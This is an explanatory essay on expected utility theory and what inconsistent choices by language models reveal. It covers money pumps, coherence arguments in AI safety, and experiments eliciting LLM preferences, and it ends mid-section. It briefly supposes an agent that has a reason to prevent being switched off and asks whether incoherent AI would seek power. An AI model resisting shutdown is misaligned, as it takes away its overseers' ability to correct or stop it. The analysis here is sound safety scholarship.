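# What an AI system's inconsistent choices reveal about whether it is an expected-utility agent

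## What is a coherent agent, and what counts as a deviation?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent's preferences, beliefs and choices fit together. According to expected utility theory, its orthodox branch, an agent who is unsure what an act will lead to should weigh the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results, and take the act with the highest total. Economists and philosophers developed the theory with people in mind, but people depart from it in regular ways. More recently, researchers have taken the tests used on people and applied them to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They give a model many choices and check whether one consistent set of preferences could have produced all its answers. Quite often, none could. How much this reveals about the model depends a good deal on what the theory requires.

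### Preferences, lotteries and utility

To prefer one option to another is, roughly, to find it more desirable or more worth choosing. The mathematics starts from a weaker relation, "at least as good as", written $\succeq$. An agent strictly prefers $A$ to $B$, written $A \succ B$, when $A \succeq B$ holds and $B \succeq A$ does not. It is indifferent, written $A \sim B$, when both hold, which means it judges the two options equally good. When neither holds, the agent has a *preferential gap* between them.

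A *lottery* is an option with a set of possible outcomes and a probability for each. The lottery $pA + (1-p)B$ yields $A$ with probability $p$ and $B$ otherwise. A sure thing is a lottery whose single outcome has probability 1, and the outcomes of a lottery can themselves be lotteries.

A *utility function* $u$ gives every outcome a number, higher for better. The expected utility of a lottery $L$, with outcomes $o_i$ and probabilities $p_i$, is the probability-weighted average of those numbers:

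$$EU(L) = \sum_i p_i \, u(o_i)$$

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Carrying the umbrella has a utility of 5 in any weather, getting wet has a utility of 0, and walking dry with free hands has a utility of 10. Leaving the umbrella at home then has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, against 5 for taking it, so the walker should take it. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes are still ranked in the same order, but leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 4.4, against 4 for taking it, so the walker should leave it. Utilities must therefore represent how far apart the outcomes are in value, as well as their order.

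Lotteries make those distances measurable. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), someone likes Cardiff better than Bangkok and Bangkok better than Amsterdam as a holiday. We can offer this person a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam and vary the odds until the lottery is exactly as attractive as Bangkok. If that happens at a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, then Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff, so it gets 0.75 if Amsterdam is at 0 and Cardiff is at 1. A scale with Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5 works equally well, and there Bangkok gets 4. The two scales differ in where zero lies and how big a unit is, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do.

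### The four axioms

All this presupposes that the holidaymaker values lotteries by their expected utility. Why would anyone's preferences have that form? In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave an answer that starts from preferences alone. They laid down four conditions, for any lotteries $A$, $B$ and $C$:

1. *Completeness*: $A \succeq B$ or $B \succeq A$, or both. The agent can rank any pair.
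2. *Transitivity*: if $A \succeq B$ and $B \succeq C$, then $A \succeq C$.
3. *Continuity*: if $A \succeq B \succeq C$, then for some probability $p$, $pA + (1-p)C \sim B$. Some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the thing in between.
4. *Independence*: for any $p$ above 0, $A \succeq B$ if and only if $pA + (1-p)C \succeq pB + (1-p)C$. Mixing the same third thing into both sides, in the same proportion, leaves the ranking alone.

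Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function $u$ such that

$$L \succeq M \iff EU(L) \geq EU(M)$$

for every pair of lotteries $L$ and $M$. The function is unique up to scale and zero point: any other function that does the job has the form $a \cdot u + b$ with $a$ positive. Decision theorists call a result of this kind a *representation theorem*. An agent whose preferences admit such a representation is an *expected-utility agent*, and *coherence* means satisfying the axioms that make the representation possible. Leonard Savage proved a more general theorem in 1954 for situations in which nobody supplies the odds. From preferences among acts whose results depend on the state of the world, his axioms yield the agent's probabilities as well as its utilities.

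In these theorems, $u$ summarizes the agent's preferences and may correspond to nothing inside the agent, so the theorems do not imply that the agent calculates anything. They also do not restrict what the agent wants. Someone who consistently prefers losing money to winning it is coherent.

Philosophers dispute every one of the axioms as a requirement of rationality. Continuity implies that some gamble between death and a gain of \$10 is acceptable, which sounds absurd, though people accept such a gamble when they cross a road to pick up a \$10 bill. Completeness is harder to defend, and the difficulty bears directly on language models. A reasonable person might be unable to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty, so if a preference is a judgement, completeness can fail. But many economists take preference to be nothing more than choice, and on that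 view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, completeness holds automatically wherever the agent has to choose something. An experiment that forces a choice therefore cannot find a gap in any agent's preferences.

### Two broken axioms

Transitivity fails most plainly in a *preference cycle*. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes an academic in 1955 with three possible contracts: a full professorship at \$5,000 ($A$), an associate professorship at \$5,500 ($B$) and an assistant professorship at \$6,000 ($C$). The academic prefers $A$ to $B$ and $B$ to $C$, because each step up in prestige costs only a little salary. But $C$ pays a lot more than $A$, so the academic prefers $C$ to $A$. No utility function can represent these preferences, because it would need $u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A)$.

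The dean notices this and offers a series of trades. The academic starts with $A$ and pays \$20 to swap it for $C$, which the academic prefers. Another \$20 turns $C$ into $B$, and a third \$20 turns $B$ back into $A$. Each trade is an improvement by the academic's own preferences, yet after all three the academic holds the original contract and is \$60 poorer, and the dean can start again. This is a *money pump*. It works only because the academic judges each trade in isolation. An academic who looked ahead could stop partway, and Gustafsson builds more elaborate pumps for that case. Showing that a real agent violates transitivity does not settle whether it can be exploited in this way.

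Violations of independence are subtler, and people who commit them often stand by their choices. The French economist Maurice Allais published the classic example in 1953. In one version, someone draws one of a hundred numbered tickets, and the lotteries pay as follows.

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L_1$ | \$0 | \$2,500 | \$2,400 |
| $L_2$ | \$2,400 | \$2,400 | \$2,400 |
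| $L_3$ | \$0 | \$2,500 | \$0 |
| $L_4$ | \$2,400 | \$2,400 | \$0 |

Many people take $L_2$ over $L_1$, because it is a sure thing, and $L_3$ over $L_4$, because they may well end up with nothing anyway and the bigger prize is worth one extra losing ticket. Each choice sounds sensible. Together they fit no utility function. Preferring $L_2$ to $L_1$ means

$$u(2400) > 0.01\,u(0) + 0.33\,u(2500) + 0.66\,u(2400),$$

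or, after subtracting the last term from both sides, $0.34\,u(2400) > 0.01\,u(0) + 0.33\,u(2500)$. Preferring $L_3$ to $L_4$ gives exactly the reverse inequality once the shared $0.66\,u(0)$ drops out. The two pairs of lotteries differ only in the last column, where both members of a pair pay the same, and by independence that column should make no difference.

*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) draws attention to a rival to this standard diagnosis, proposed by the philosopher Isaac Levi. Levi dropped the assumption that an agent can compare any two alternatives, and showed that the same choices then do not violate independence. So even a clean, repeatable pattern of choices establishes only that at least one axiom failed, not which one.

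### Arguing backwards from a violation

The inference from "these choices break an axiom" to "this is not an expected-utility agent" uses *modus tollens*, or denying the consequent, which concludes "not P" from "if P then Q" and "not Q". *Evaluating Deductive Logic*, part of an open textbook from the University of Minnesota, lists it among the valid forms. It is valid because "if P then Q" is equivalent to its *contrapositive*, "if not Q then not P". For example, if rain in the night would have left the lawn wet this morning, and the lawn is dry, then it did not rain in the night.

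*Denying the antecedent* is a similar-looking but invalid argument. If rain in the night always leaves the lawn wet, a night without rain doesn't prove that the lawn is dry, because someone may have left the sprinkler on. This fallacy cannot arise within the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem itself, because preferences satisfy the axioms if and only if they have an expected-utility representation. It can arise when someone uses the theorem to predict how a system will behave. Suppose someone believes that any expected-utility agent would resist being switched off, finds a preference cycle in an AI system, and concludes that this system would not resist. Even if the first belief is true, the conclusion does not follow, because other kinds of agents might also resist.

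The valid form of the argument can show only that an agent is not an expected-utility agent. That description covers both an agent with one cycle among ten thousand rankings and an agent that tosses a coin every time, though they have little else in common. The argument also depends on its second premise, that the agent's preferences are cyclic. A cycle in the agent's recorded answers is evidence of this, provided the answers express its preferences and the options meant the same thing each time they came up.

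### Getting a choice out of a language model

The second premise is harder to establish for a language model, because the model only produces text, one *token* (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Researchers usually use a *forced choice*, a question with two options and no way to abstain. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) used forced choices to compare 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, across 23 models. The prompt presents two outcomes as options A and B, asks which state of the world the model would prefer, and tells it to reply with only "A" or "B".

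The letter that comes back is a random draw. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, set out the mechanism. For every token $i$ in its vocabulary the model computes a score $u_i$, called a *logit*, and a rule called *softmax* turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}}$$

Here $\tau$ is the *temperature*, a setting that the user of a model can often choose. Suppose the token "A" scores 2, "B" scores 1, and everything else scores too low to matter. At temperature 1 the model answers "A" about 73% of the time. At temperature 0.5 the figure is 88%, and as the temperature falls towards zero it approaches 100%. The model and the question have not changed at all. (The formula is one that economists already use for human choice with a random element.)

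Researchers therefore record a frequency. For models with public weights, Buchanan and Foster read the scores for "A" and "B" directly, in a single pass. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the inner workings of their models hidden, so researchers have to ask the same question repeatedly and count the answers. Mazeika and colleagues put most of their prompts to the model ten times at temperature 1.0, which is a small sample. A model that picks the parrot 60% of the time in the long run will pick it four times or fewer in about one in six batches of ten, and a researcher who goes by the majority will then record the wrong preference.

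Mazeika and colleagues also swap the two options and pool the counts, because models sometimes answer "A" whichever outcome is listed there. They interpret this habit as a way for the model to express indifference when the prompt does not allow it to, and pooling turns it into an even split. Two other studies count the same habit as a violation of an axiom, but they cite different axioms. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) ask a model to choose between \$100 today and \$105 tomorrow, then ask again with the order reversed. If its choice changes, they count this as a violation of completeness. Buchanan and Foster use "completeness" to mean how much of the probability falls on the permitted letters. In their study, a bias towards one letter instead lowers the score for what they call reflexivity, which requires two labels for the same asset to be equally likely.

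The wording of a test also affects what it shows. To check continuity, Tak and colleagues offer a sure \$20 against a lottery between \$30 and \$10, and raise the chance of the \$30 from zero to 100% in steps of five points. A coherent chooser should switch from the sure \$20 to the lottery once and never switch back. To check independence, they have the model compare two prizes, then compare them again after the same third prize is mixed into both. In both tests the prompt instructs the model to maximise its monetary gain. Passing therefore shows that a model can pursue a goal someone gave it, but is little evidence of any preferences it has by default.

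A model that chooses the parrot doesn't receive one, so its answer is a *stated preference*, a report of what it would prefer. People's stated preferences differ systematically from their *revealed preferences*, which they show by what they pick when they must live with the choice. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) tried to measure revealed preferences in twenty models by making each model carry out the task it picked. A model might choose between sorting a list alphabetically and sorting one twice as long, or between answering two questions from Quora, and then had to do the one it chose. For long professional tasks, the experimenters stopped the work after 300 tokens, but the model could not know this when it chose.

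Experiments with people use the same logic, except that money is at stake. For a model, the only stake is the task itself, and it is an open question whether a longer list matters to a model in anything like the way losing \$20 matters to a person. Wang and colleagues avoid this question by defining a preference as a disposition to choose one thing over another, with no claim about feelings. Buchanan and Foster count a model's naming one of two investment portfolios as a revealed preference, though the model never holds either. By the stricter standard of Wang and colleagues, that is a stated preference.

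A preference cycle in a language model is a pattern in three choice frequencies, each from a separate prompt and usually about things the model will never receive. Because the experimenter observes answers rather than the preferences the theorem describes, it is unclear what we learn about a model when its choices break an axiom.

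## What follows when an agent breaks the axioms?

According to one influential argument, a system that visibly breaks the axioms cannot be very strongly optimised. The standard statement is Eliezer Yudkowsky's Arbital article *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*. Yudkowsky argues that breaking the axioms leads an agent to lose things it values, and that any process strong enough to produce a very capable agent will tend to remove losses that are easy to spot.

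### Why optimisation should remove incoherence

A money pump turns a preference cycle into a loss. Yudkowsky constructs a similar loss from the violation of independence in the Allais paradox, using simpler numbers than the original. Gamble 1A pays \$1 million for certain, and 1B pays \$5 million with a 90% chance. Gamble 2A pays \$1 million with a 10% chance, and 2B pays \$5 million with a 9% chance. Most people choose 1A from the first pair and 2B from the second. But 2A is a 10% chance of getting 1A, and 2B is a 10% chance of getting 1B, so independence requires choosing A both times or B both times.

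Suppose that two ten-sided dice give a number from 00 to 99. Gamble 2A pays a million on 90 to 99, and 2B pays five million on 91 to 99. A switch, initially set to A, determines which gamble the agent holds. The agent prefers 2B, so it pays a penny to move the switch to B. If the first die, which gives the tens digit, comes up 9, A now means a sure million and B a 90% chance of five million. The agent now prefers A, so it pays another penny to switch back. If the first die shows anything else, the agent wins nothing under either setting and has lost a penny. In both cases, it would have done better to leave the switch alone. Decision theorists call this a *dominated strategy*, meaning that another available strategy leaves the agent better off by its own preferences, whatever happens.

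Several processes could remove behaviour in which an agent repeatedly spends money to end up where it started. An agent that can examine and change itself may notice the small losses. Its programmers would not want a system that wastes money this way, and training by reward will favour behaviour that avoids the losses. These processes only have to respond to particular losses and need not aim at rationality.

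Perfect coherence requires more computation than any agent with finite computing power can do. Yudkowsky gives the example of an agent that is asked how likely an unproved mathematical statement is to be true, and gives a low figure. It is then asked how likely it is that the statement and a lemma are both true. If the lemma suggests a proof, the agent may give a higher figure, although two statements can never be more probable together than one of them alone. Yudkowsky therefore claims only that people will not be able to predict any large and specific violation in a sufficiently optimised agent. Such an agent could itself find and remove any violation simple enough for people to work out. Yudkowsky's title includes the word "appear" because an observer with much more computing power might still find plenty of incoherence.

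### Reading the argument backwards

If people can predict that a system will violate the axioms in ways that leave it worse off, the system is not strongly and broadly optimised.

Yudkowsky limits his claim to "costly" incoherence because some forms may do an agent no harm, in which case nothing pushes it to use even a little computation to remove them. A language model that ranks imaginary parrots in a circle loses nothing by it, so the cycle is weak evidence of how well optimised the model is at anything else. An optimisation process might also miss a particular form of incoherence. Visible incoherence doesn't prove that a system is weak either, because a system can be powerful without being highly optimised. For example, a developer might run a fixed set of algorithms on an enormous amount of hardware and prevent the result from modifying itself. Yudkowsky also expects some highly optimised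 designs to escape the argument, and allows that something better than expected utility theory may exist. He advises developers not to make a system's safety depend on its becoming coherent.

Because there are so many exceptions, the argument is about what is likely, and *modus tollens* doesn't carry over neatly to likelihoods. The chance that a system showing a cycle is strongly optimised depends partly on how common such systems are among those tested. Suppose 5% of strongly optimised systems would show a cycle on some test, against 50% of all others. If half the systems that researchers test are strongly optimised, a system that shows a cycle has a 9% chance of being one of them. If nine in ten are, the chance is 47%.

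### Is there a theorem behind it?

Defenders often present the first step as proven: an agent that can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to pursue a dominated strategy. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, examined the results cited for this claim and found that none of them proves it.

| Theorem | Conclusion | What is missing |
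|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann-Morgenstern, Savage, Bolker-Jeffrey | Preferences fit an expected-utility representation if they satisfy certain axioms | Any link to dominated strategies |
| Dutch book theorems | An agent will accept bets that guarantee a loss if its degrees of belief break the rules of probability | Any constraint on preferences |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities | Preferences and losses |
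| Complete class theorem | A policy avoids domination only if it maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities | A reason to have complete and transitive preferences, which the theorem assumes |

Money-pump arguments link breaking the axioms to losses. But they rely on assumptions about how an agent will choose, and those assumptions may not hold for a given agent.

Several readers objected that the title "There are no coherence theorems" was wrong, because von Neumann and Morgenstern's result is obviously a theorem about coherence. Thornley answered that people may use the label as they like, but no cited theorem implies the claim that the argument about AI needs, which is that agents are liable to pursue dominated strategies unless they can be represented as maximizing expected utility. That answer seems right. The complete class theorem comes closest, but it assumes two of the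 axioms that the argument is meant to establish.

### Agents with gaps in their preferences

Thornley goes further and argues that the missing theorem is false. The counterexample is an agent with a preferential gap, which is easy to confuse with indifference. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollar bills will prefer whichever pot gains an extra dollar. But if they can't rank a Fabergé egg against a long-lost wedding album, they may still be unable to rank them when the egg comes with a dollar. We can't distinguish these attitudes from a single forced choice, but we might from a series of choices with small improvements.

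Gaps can also produce false cycles. Suppose this person always prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg alone, and picks arbitrarily whenever the album is an option. A forced-choice experiment could record them choosing the egg with a dollar over the egg, the egg over the album, and the album over the egg with a dollar. These choices look like a preference cycle, but the person has only one strict preference among the three options.

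The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a way to exploit such an agent, and Gustafsson later discussed it. The agent prefers $A$ to a slightly worse version, $A^-$, and has a gap between $B$ and each of them. It starts with $A$. Someone offers it $B$ for $A$, then $A^-$ for $B$. Neither swap goes against the agent's preferences, so it may accept both and end up with $A^-$ when it could have kept $A$.

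But the agent's preferences don't require it to make both swaps either. Thornley's agent follows the rule of never choosing an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. After swapping $A$ for $B$, it may keep $B$ but will refuse $A^-$, so it ends with something it does not consider worse than what it started with. No single utility function represents its preferences, because they are incomplete, yet it has not pursued a dominated strategy.

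Thornley shows that using the rule as a defence never makes the agent act against its own preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can reason backwards from the last one. Suppose the agent has turned down $X$ and now faces $Y$ and $Z$. The rule could make it act against its preferences only if $Y$ is worse than $X$, so that the rule excludes $Y$, and $Z$ is worse than $Y$. By transitivity, $Z$ is then also worse than $X$. An agent that foresaw this would have taken $X$ and never faced the choice between $Y$ and $Z$.

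Thornley's rule originally barred an agent from choosing any option worse than one it had already turned down. A commenter pointed out that an agent that passed up \$10 for a lottery ticket and lost would then have to refuse a free \$9. Thornley agreed and limited the rule to cases where the agent has learned nothing new since turning down the earlier option.

Gustafsson has a more elaborate money pump for completeness, meant to force the agent into a loss. It depends on *decision-tree separability*, the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point. If so, it doesn't matter that the agent once held $A$, and swapping $B$ for $A^-$ cannot be irrational. Yet the two swaps together are irrational, since they leave the agent worse off than it needed to be. Gustafsson also assumes that an irrational sequence must contain at least one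 irrational choice, so the first swap, of $A$ for $B$, must be irrational. Rationality therefore requires the agent to keep $A$ whenever the alternative is to go on to a choice between $A^-$ and $B$. In a longer series of choices, this requirement leads an agent with gaps to a loss.

Thornley replies that Gustafsson is writing about what rationality requires, whereas the argument about AI is a prediction. Separability would support that prediction only if advanced systems in fact satisfied it, and a system that remembers what it turned down does not. One commenter also rejects Gustafsson's requirement itself. If someone cannot rank apples against bananas, Gustafsson's reasoning implies that a banana is better for them than a gamble that almost certainly gives them an apple but has a tiny chance of giving them a slightly worse banana. The commenter objects that such a small drawback could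 settle the choice if the person valued the two fruits equally, but this person cannot compare them.

In the discussion under the post, Yudkowsky said he would swap the unranked goods in whichever direction helped complete the money pump, and that an agent with no preference between them should not object. An agent with Thornley's rule would object. Yudkowsky then asked for a concrete case of a powerful agent that steers the future, violates the theory and is not dominated. Without one, he suggested, Thornley's example resembled a rock, which nobody can exploit because it wants nothing. Thornley answered that a rock counts as indifferent between everything, so its preferences are complete, and that one can add a preference gap to an arbitrarily powerful agent. Yudkowsky wanted to see specific choices in specific situations, and the two did not resolve their disagreement.

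Another commenter pointed out that each refusal under the rule commits the agent to acting as if it had ranked the options. Thornley conceded that after a wide enough variety of decisions the agent must behave as if its preferences were complete, although that might take a very long time. A different commenter challenged the assumption that the agent foresees later trades. Suppose the agent prefers $A$ to $B$ and $B$ to $C$, with a gap between $A$ and $C$. Offered $A$ or $C$, it may take $C$, then pay a penny to switch to $B$ and a second penny to switch to $A$. The rule would forbid the switch to $B$, which is worse than the $A$ it turned down, but refusing leaves it with $C$, which is worse than $B$. An agent that knew about the later trades would have taken $A$ at once. Thornley admitted being less confident than before that real AI systems would know about such trades in advance.

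The counterexample refutes the universal claim, but it does not show that training is likely to produce an agent of this kind. It also does little to protect an agent with a real preference cycle, which can stop trading partway round the cycle only by refusing a trade that it strictly prefers. Thornley accepts that the simple money pump counts against cycles, but denies that it establishes transitivity or completeness.

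### A pressure towards coherence

Agents can have an incentive to be coherent even if no theorem shows that they must be. Grace (2021) defends this weaker view in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. An incoherent agent could revise its own preferences, the people or training processes that produce it could make it more coherent, or agents that waste less could outcompete it.

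In one of Grace's examples, an assistant buys its user a gym membership. It agrees to \$5 a week, upgrades to \$7 for a version with morning classes, and then saves \$1 by giving up everything except the evenings. The user now pays \$6 for something no better than the \$5 membership. If the mechanism behind the assistant's choices favours better memberships and more money, but weighs them differently in each comparison, then the assistant is giving away money that it values and has a reason to change. An observer could always suppose instead that the assistant wanted exactly this sequence of deals. The next section discusses whether that move makes every behaviour coherent.

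Nobody knows how much pressure an incoherent agent is under to become coherent. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a page written mainly by Grace, lists what it would take for an agent to reform without outside help. The agent has to detect the incoherence, face a risk of loss large enough to bother with, be able to change its preferences, and be motivated by the prospect of loss to change them. Humans have had hundreds of thousands of years of evolution, and Grace notes that they still make Allais's choices.

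It is not obvious that an incoherent agent should want to become coherent. AI Impacts imagines an agent that prefers apples to pears, pears to quinces and quinces to apples, and prefers any fruit to nothing. It will pay a little for each swap and end up with the fruit it started with. An observer would call this waste, but the agent paid for three improvements and could just as well conclude that losing the money was good. Yudkowsky's example is an agent that pays for taxi rides in a circle between three cities. He avoids the difficulty by assuming that the agent's preferences about location are incoherent but its preference for money, or for something money can buy, is coherent. The loss can then be measured in money. If the agent's valuation of money is also incoherent, some of its preferences have to change, but the argument does not determine which. Grace leaves open whether a truly incoherent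 creature should want to reform by its own standards. Pressure from developers and competitors avoids this problem because they can apply their own standards of waste.

In *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (dated 2025 on PhilPeople), Adam Bales examines the same pressure. He points out that no one has built a money pump that guarantees a loss for agents that violate continuity, and he questions whether immunity to the other pumps is worth what an agent would give up for it. A pump does harm only if someone knows the agent's preferences, controls the relevant goods and wants to exploit the agent. That person could often use fraud or force instead, and coherence doesn't protect against either. The effort spent on satisfying the axioms could also have gone into something else, such as understanding financial markets better. The agent itself may even object to becoming coherent. If it prefers $A$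 to $B$, $B$ to $C$ and $C$ to $A$, a coherent successor must lack one of those preferences. A successor that prefers $A$ to $C$ will spend resources on replacing $C$ with $A$, which the original agent regards as using resources to make things worse.

Company boards show that incoherence can survive competitive pressure. If Alice ranks three plans $Z$, $X$, $Y$ from best to worst, Bob ranks them $X$, $Y$, $Z$, and Carol ranks them $Y$, $Z$, $X$, then by majority vote the board prefers $X$ to $Y$, $Y$ to $Z$, and $Z$ to $X$. Many firms still decide by majority vote despite fierce competition. Bales concludes that optimisation will push AI systems towards approximate coherence, mostly in situations they are likely to meet. On this view, a preference cycle among options a system is unlikely to face is weak evidence about how strongly anyone has optimised it.

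### Which inferences go through?

Several conclusions that people draw from a broken axiom differ a great deal in how much support they have.

| Starting point | Conclusion | Status |
|---|---|---|
| These preferences break an axiom | No utility function represents them | Valid |
| The system shows costly, predictable incoherence | It is not strongly optimised | Conditional on the optimisation argument, and only probable |
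| It is not an expected-utility agent | It has no goals | Invalid |
| It is not an expected-utility agent | It will not seek power | Invalid |
| It is not an expected-utility agent | It will not resist shutdown | Invalid |

If an agent's preferences break the axioms, they can't be represented as maximizing expected utility over the options as the researcher has described them. This follows from the representation theorem, without any assumptions about money pumps or training.

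The agent with cyclic preferences among apples, pears and quinces is a counterexample to all three invalid inferences. No utility function represents those preferences, but the agent still has a goal, because it prefers any of the fruits to none. It has a use for money, which buys all three, and for whatever else helps it get fruit. It also has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, because it would then get no fruit, and it ranks all three fruits above that outcome despite the cycle among them.

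Incoherence may still make an agent less forceful on average. Grace compares an incoherent agent to two people who keep taking turns at the wheel but want to go to different places, so they don't get as far as either would alone. Judging how much this applies to actual AI systems requires evidence about their capability and behaviour, which the axioms cannot provide.

### Theorems that allow for error

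Any real system breaks an exact axiom somewhere, and the contrapositive of an exact theorem gives the same conclusion for one violation as for thousands, so we learn almost nothing new from it. A theorem with an error margin is more useful because it allows for small errors and puts a number on how far the agent falls short. Suppose someone proves that if an agent's performance is within $\delta$ of the best possible, then some other quantity is within $\varepsilon$ of its true value. If we find that quantity off by more than $\varepsilon$, we can conclude that the agent's performance falls short of the best possible by more than $\delta$.

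Theorems of this kind exist, but they concern what an agent must have learned about its environment. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that observes part of an environment and makes one decision. Its *regret* is the expected utility it loses by not deciding optimally. They prove that if the agent keeps its regret below $\delta$ under a large class of interventions on the environment, its decisions determine an approximate causal model of the environment, meaning a model of what would happen under each intervention. The model is exact when regret is zero, and for small regret its error grows in proportion to $\delta$.

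The proof resembles the method of measuring someone's utility for Bangkok by varying the known odds of a lottery until they are indifferent. In the proof, though, the utility function is known and the probabilities are not. The algorithm varies the mixture of interventions until the agent's best decision changes, and these switching points give the probabilities. The theorem holds for almost all environments that meet its conditions, one of which is that the agent's decision does not alter the environment.

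Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, dropped that condition and studied agents that pursue goals over many steps. Let $P$ be the true probability that an action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Let $n$ be the largest number of successive sub-goals in the tasks the agent can handle, and let $\delta$ be its failure rate: its chance of achieving any such goal is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. From its choices alone one can then calculate an estimate $\hat{P}$ that satisfies

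$$|\hat{P} - P| \leq \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The estimate comes from either-or goals, which in effect make the agent bet on whether an action will have a given result at most $k$ times in $n$ attempts, or more than $k$ times. If the true probability of the result is 0.7 and $n$ is 100, a competent agent changes its bet when $k$ is near 70.

When $P = 0.5$, $n = 101$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the bound is about 0.07. If the estimate is off by 0.2, the agent must fall more than 10% short of the best possible success rate on some goal of length 101 or less. An estimate that is off by 0.03 doesn't support that conclusion. The bound doesn't apply to agents that care only about the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that nothing about $P$ can be worked out from the choices of such an agent, even an optimal one.

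The theorem assumes that an agent is competent but does not require it to satisfy any axioms of rationality. Richens and colleagues note that current systems do not satisfy such axioms. They contrast their result with Savage's theorem, under which one may be able to assign a utility function and beliefs to an agent that acts at random and has learned nothing. They also tested their method for recovering models on agents that break its main assumption. In a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, so the theorem provided no guarantee. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

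Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves a version for agents that choose partly at random and do well only on average. It begins with a single choice between two bets, whose chances of success are $u_L$ and $u_R$. If the agent picks the worse bet with probability $w$, its regret as a share of the best possible result is

$$\delta = w \cdot \frac{|u_L - u_R|}{\max(u_L, u_R)}.$$

An agent that tosses a coin to choose between options with chances of success of 0.51 and 0.49 has a regret of about 2%. If the chances are 0.9 and 0.1, its regret is 44%. A transitivity test that records only which option the agent chose would count a mistake the same in both cases. Regret weights each mistake by how much it lowers the chance of success, so random choices between nearly equal options add little to it. Low regret requires an agent to make only the distinctions that its tasks test,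 which limits Nayebi's result and the whole family of results it belongs to.

Two further papers extend these results. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) covers agents that choose at random or see only part of their environment, but the error bound is looser for agents that choose at random. In the earlier theorems, the agent receives its task or setting as an input. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) examines what the agent must store in memory when it has to infer this from experience instead.

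None of these theorems yields a utility function. Richens and colleagues take an agent's goal as given and recover the environment from that goal and the agent's choices. An agent that exceeds their bound does badly at some goals, but its preferences may or may not be consistent. A comparable theorem about preferences would have to start from a small measured inconsistency and bound how far the agent's choices are from those of some expected-utility agent.

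## Can any behaviour be shown to be incoherent?

Gustafsson's academic pays the dean \$60 in three trades and ends up with the original contract. A defender could reply that the academic wanted to make exactly those three trades. The same defence works for any agent. Let $h^*$ be the complete history of what the agent did and what came of it, and define

$$U(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } h = h^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

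No history scores above 1, so the agent has maximised $U$. The same construction works for a falling stone or a program that tosses a coin before every move. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used it to argue that coherence arguments alone do not show that advanced AI will pursue goals, and Grace replied to Shah.

If utility may depend on every detail of a history, the construction gives a utility function that fits any agent's choices. Inconsistent choices then cannot show that an agent is not an expected-utility agent. Saying that it is one rules out no behaviour and does not help predict any, because an observer can write down $U$ only after the agent has acted.

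The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem still has content because its axioms concern an agent's preferences between every pair of lotteries, including the many it will never face. Those preferences can be cyclic even if the options are whole histories. But the agent's behaviour is a single history, so an observer who sees only that behaviour cannot find such a cycle.

Grace answers that an agent is not coherent just because an observer can invent a utility function that fits its choices. Coherence depends on the preferences and beliefs the agent actually has. If the academic dislikes losing money, the \$60 is a loss, whatever function someone constructs afterwards. This seems right, but it assumes that we can find out what an agent wants from something other than the choices in question.

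### Limiting what utility can depend on

Another answer is to restrict the utility function in advance. Wentworth (2024), in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, considers an agent that moves from state to state in discrete steps. The agent always knows its current state, and its action determines the next one. Only the final state has value. Wentworth proves that, in this setting, some policies (complete rules for what to do in each state at each time) are optimal only if every final state is equally good.

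An example with three cities shows this. At each step, the agent can drive to any of them or stay where it is. The table lists the city the agent ends up in under each of three policies, given where it is before the last step.

| City before the last step | Stay put | Go round | Head for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | B | A |
| B | B | C | A |
| C | C | A | A |
| Values that make the policy optimal | All equal | All equal | A at least as high as B and C |

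Staying in A is optimal only if A is worth at least as much as B and C, and the same applies to staying in B or C. Staying in whichever city the agent starts in is therefore optimal only if all three are equally good. The same is true of driving round in a circle. Heading for A from every city is optimal for an agent that values A more than the others. We need to know what the agent would do from several starting points, because a single run that begins and ends in A is consistent with many different values.

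When the agent cannot get everywhere in one step, Wentworth works backwards from the end. The value of being in state $S$ at time $t$ is the value of the best state within reach:

$$V(S,t) = \max_{S'} V(S',t+1).$$

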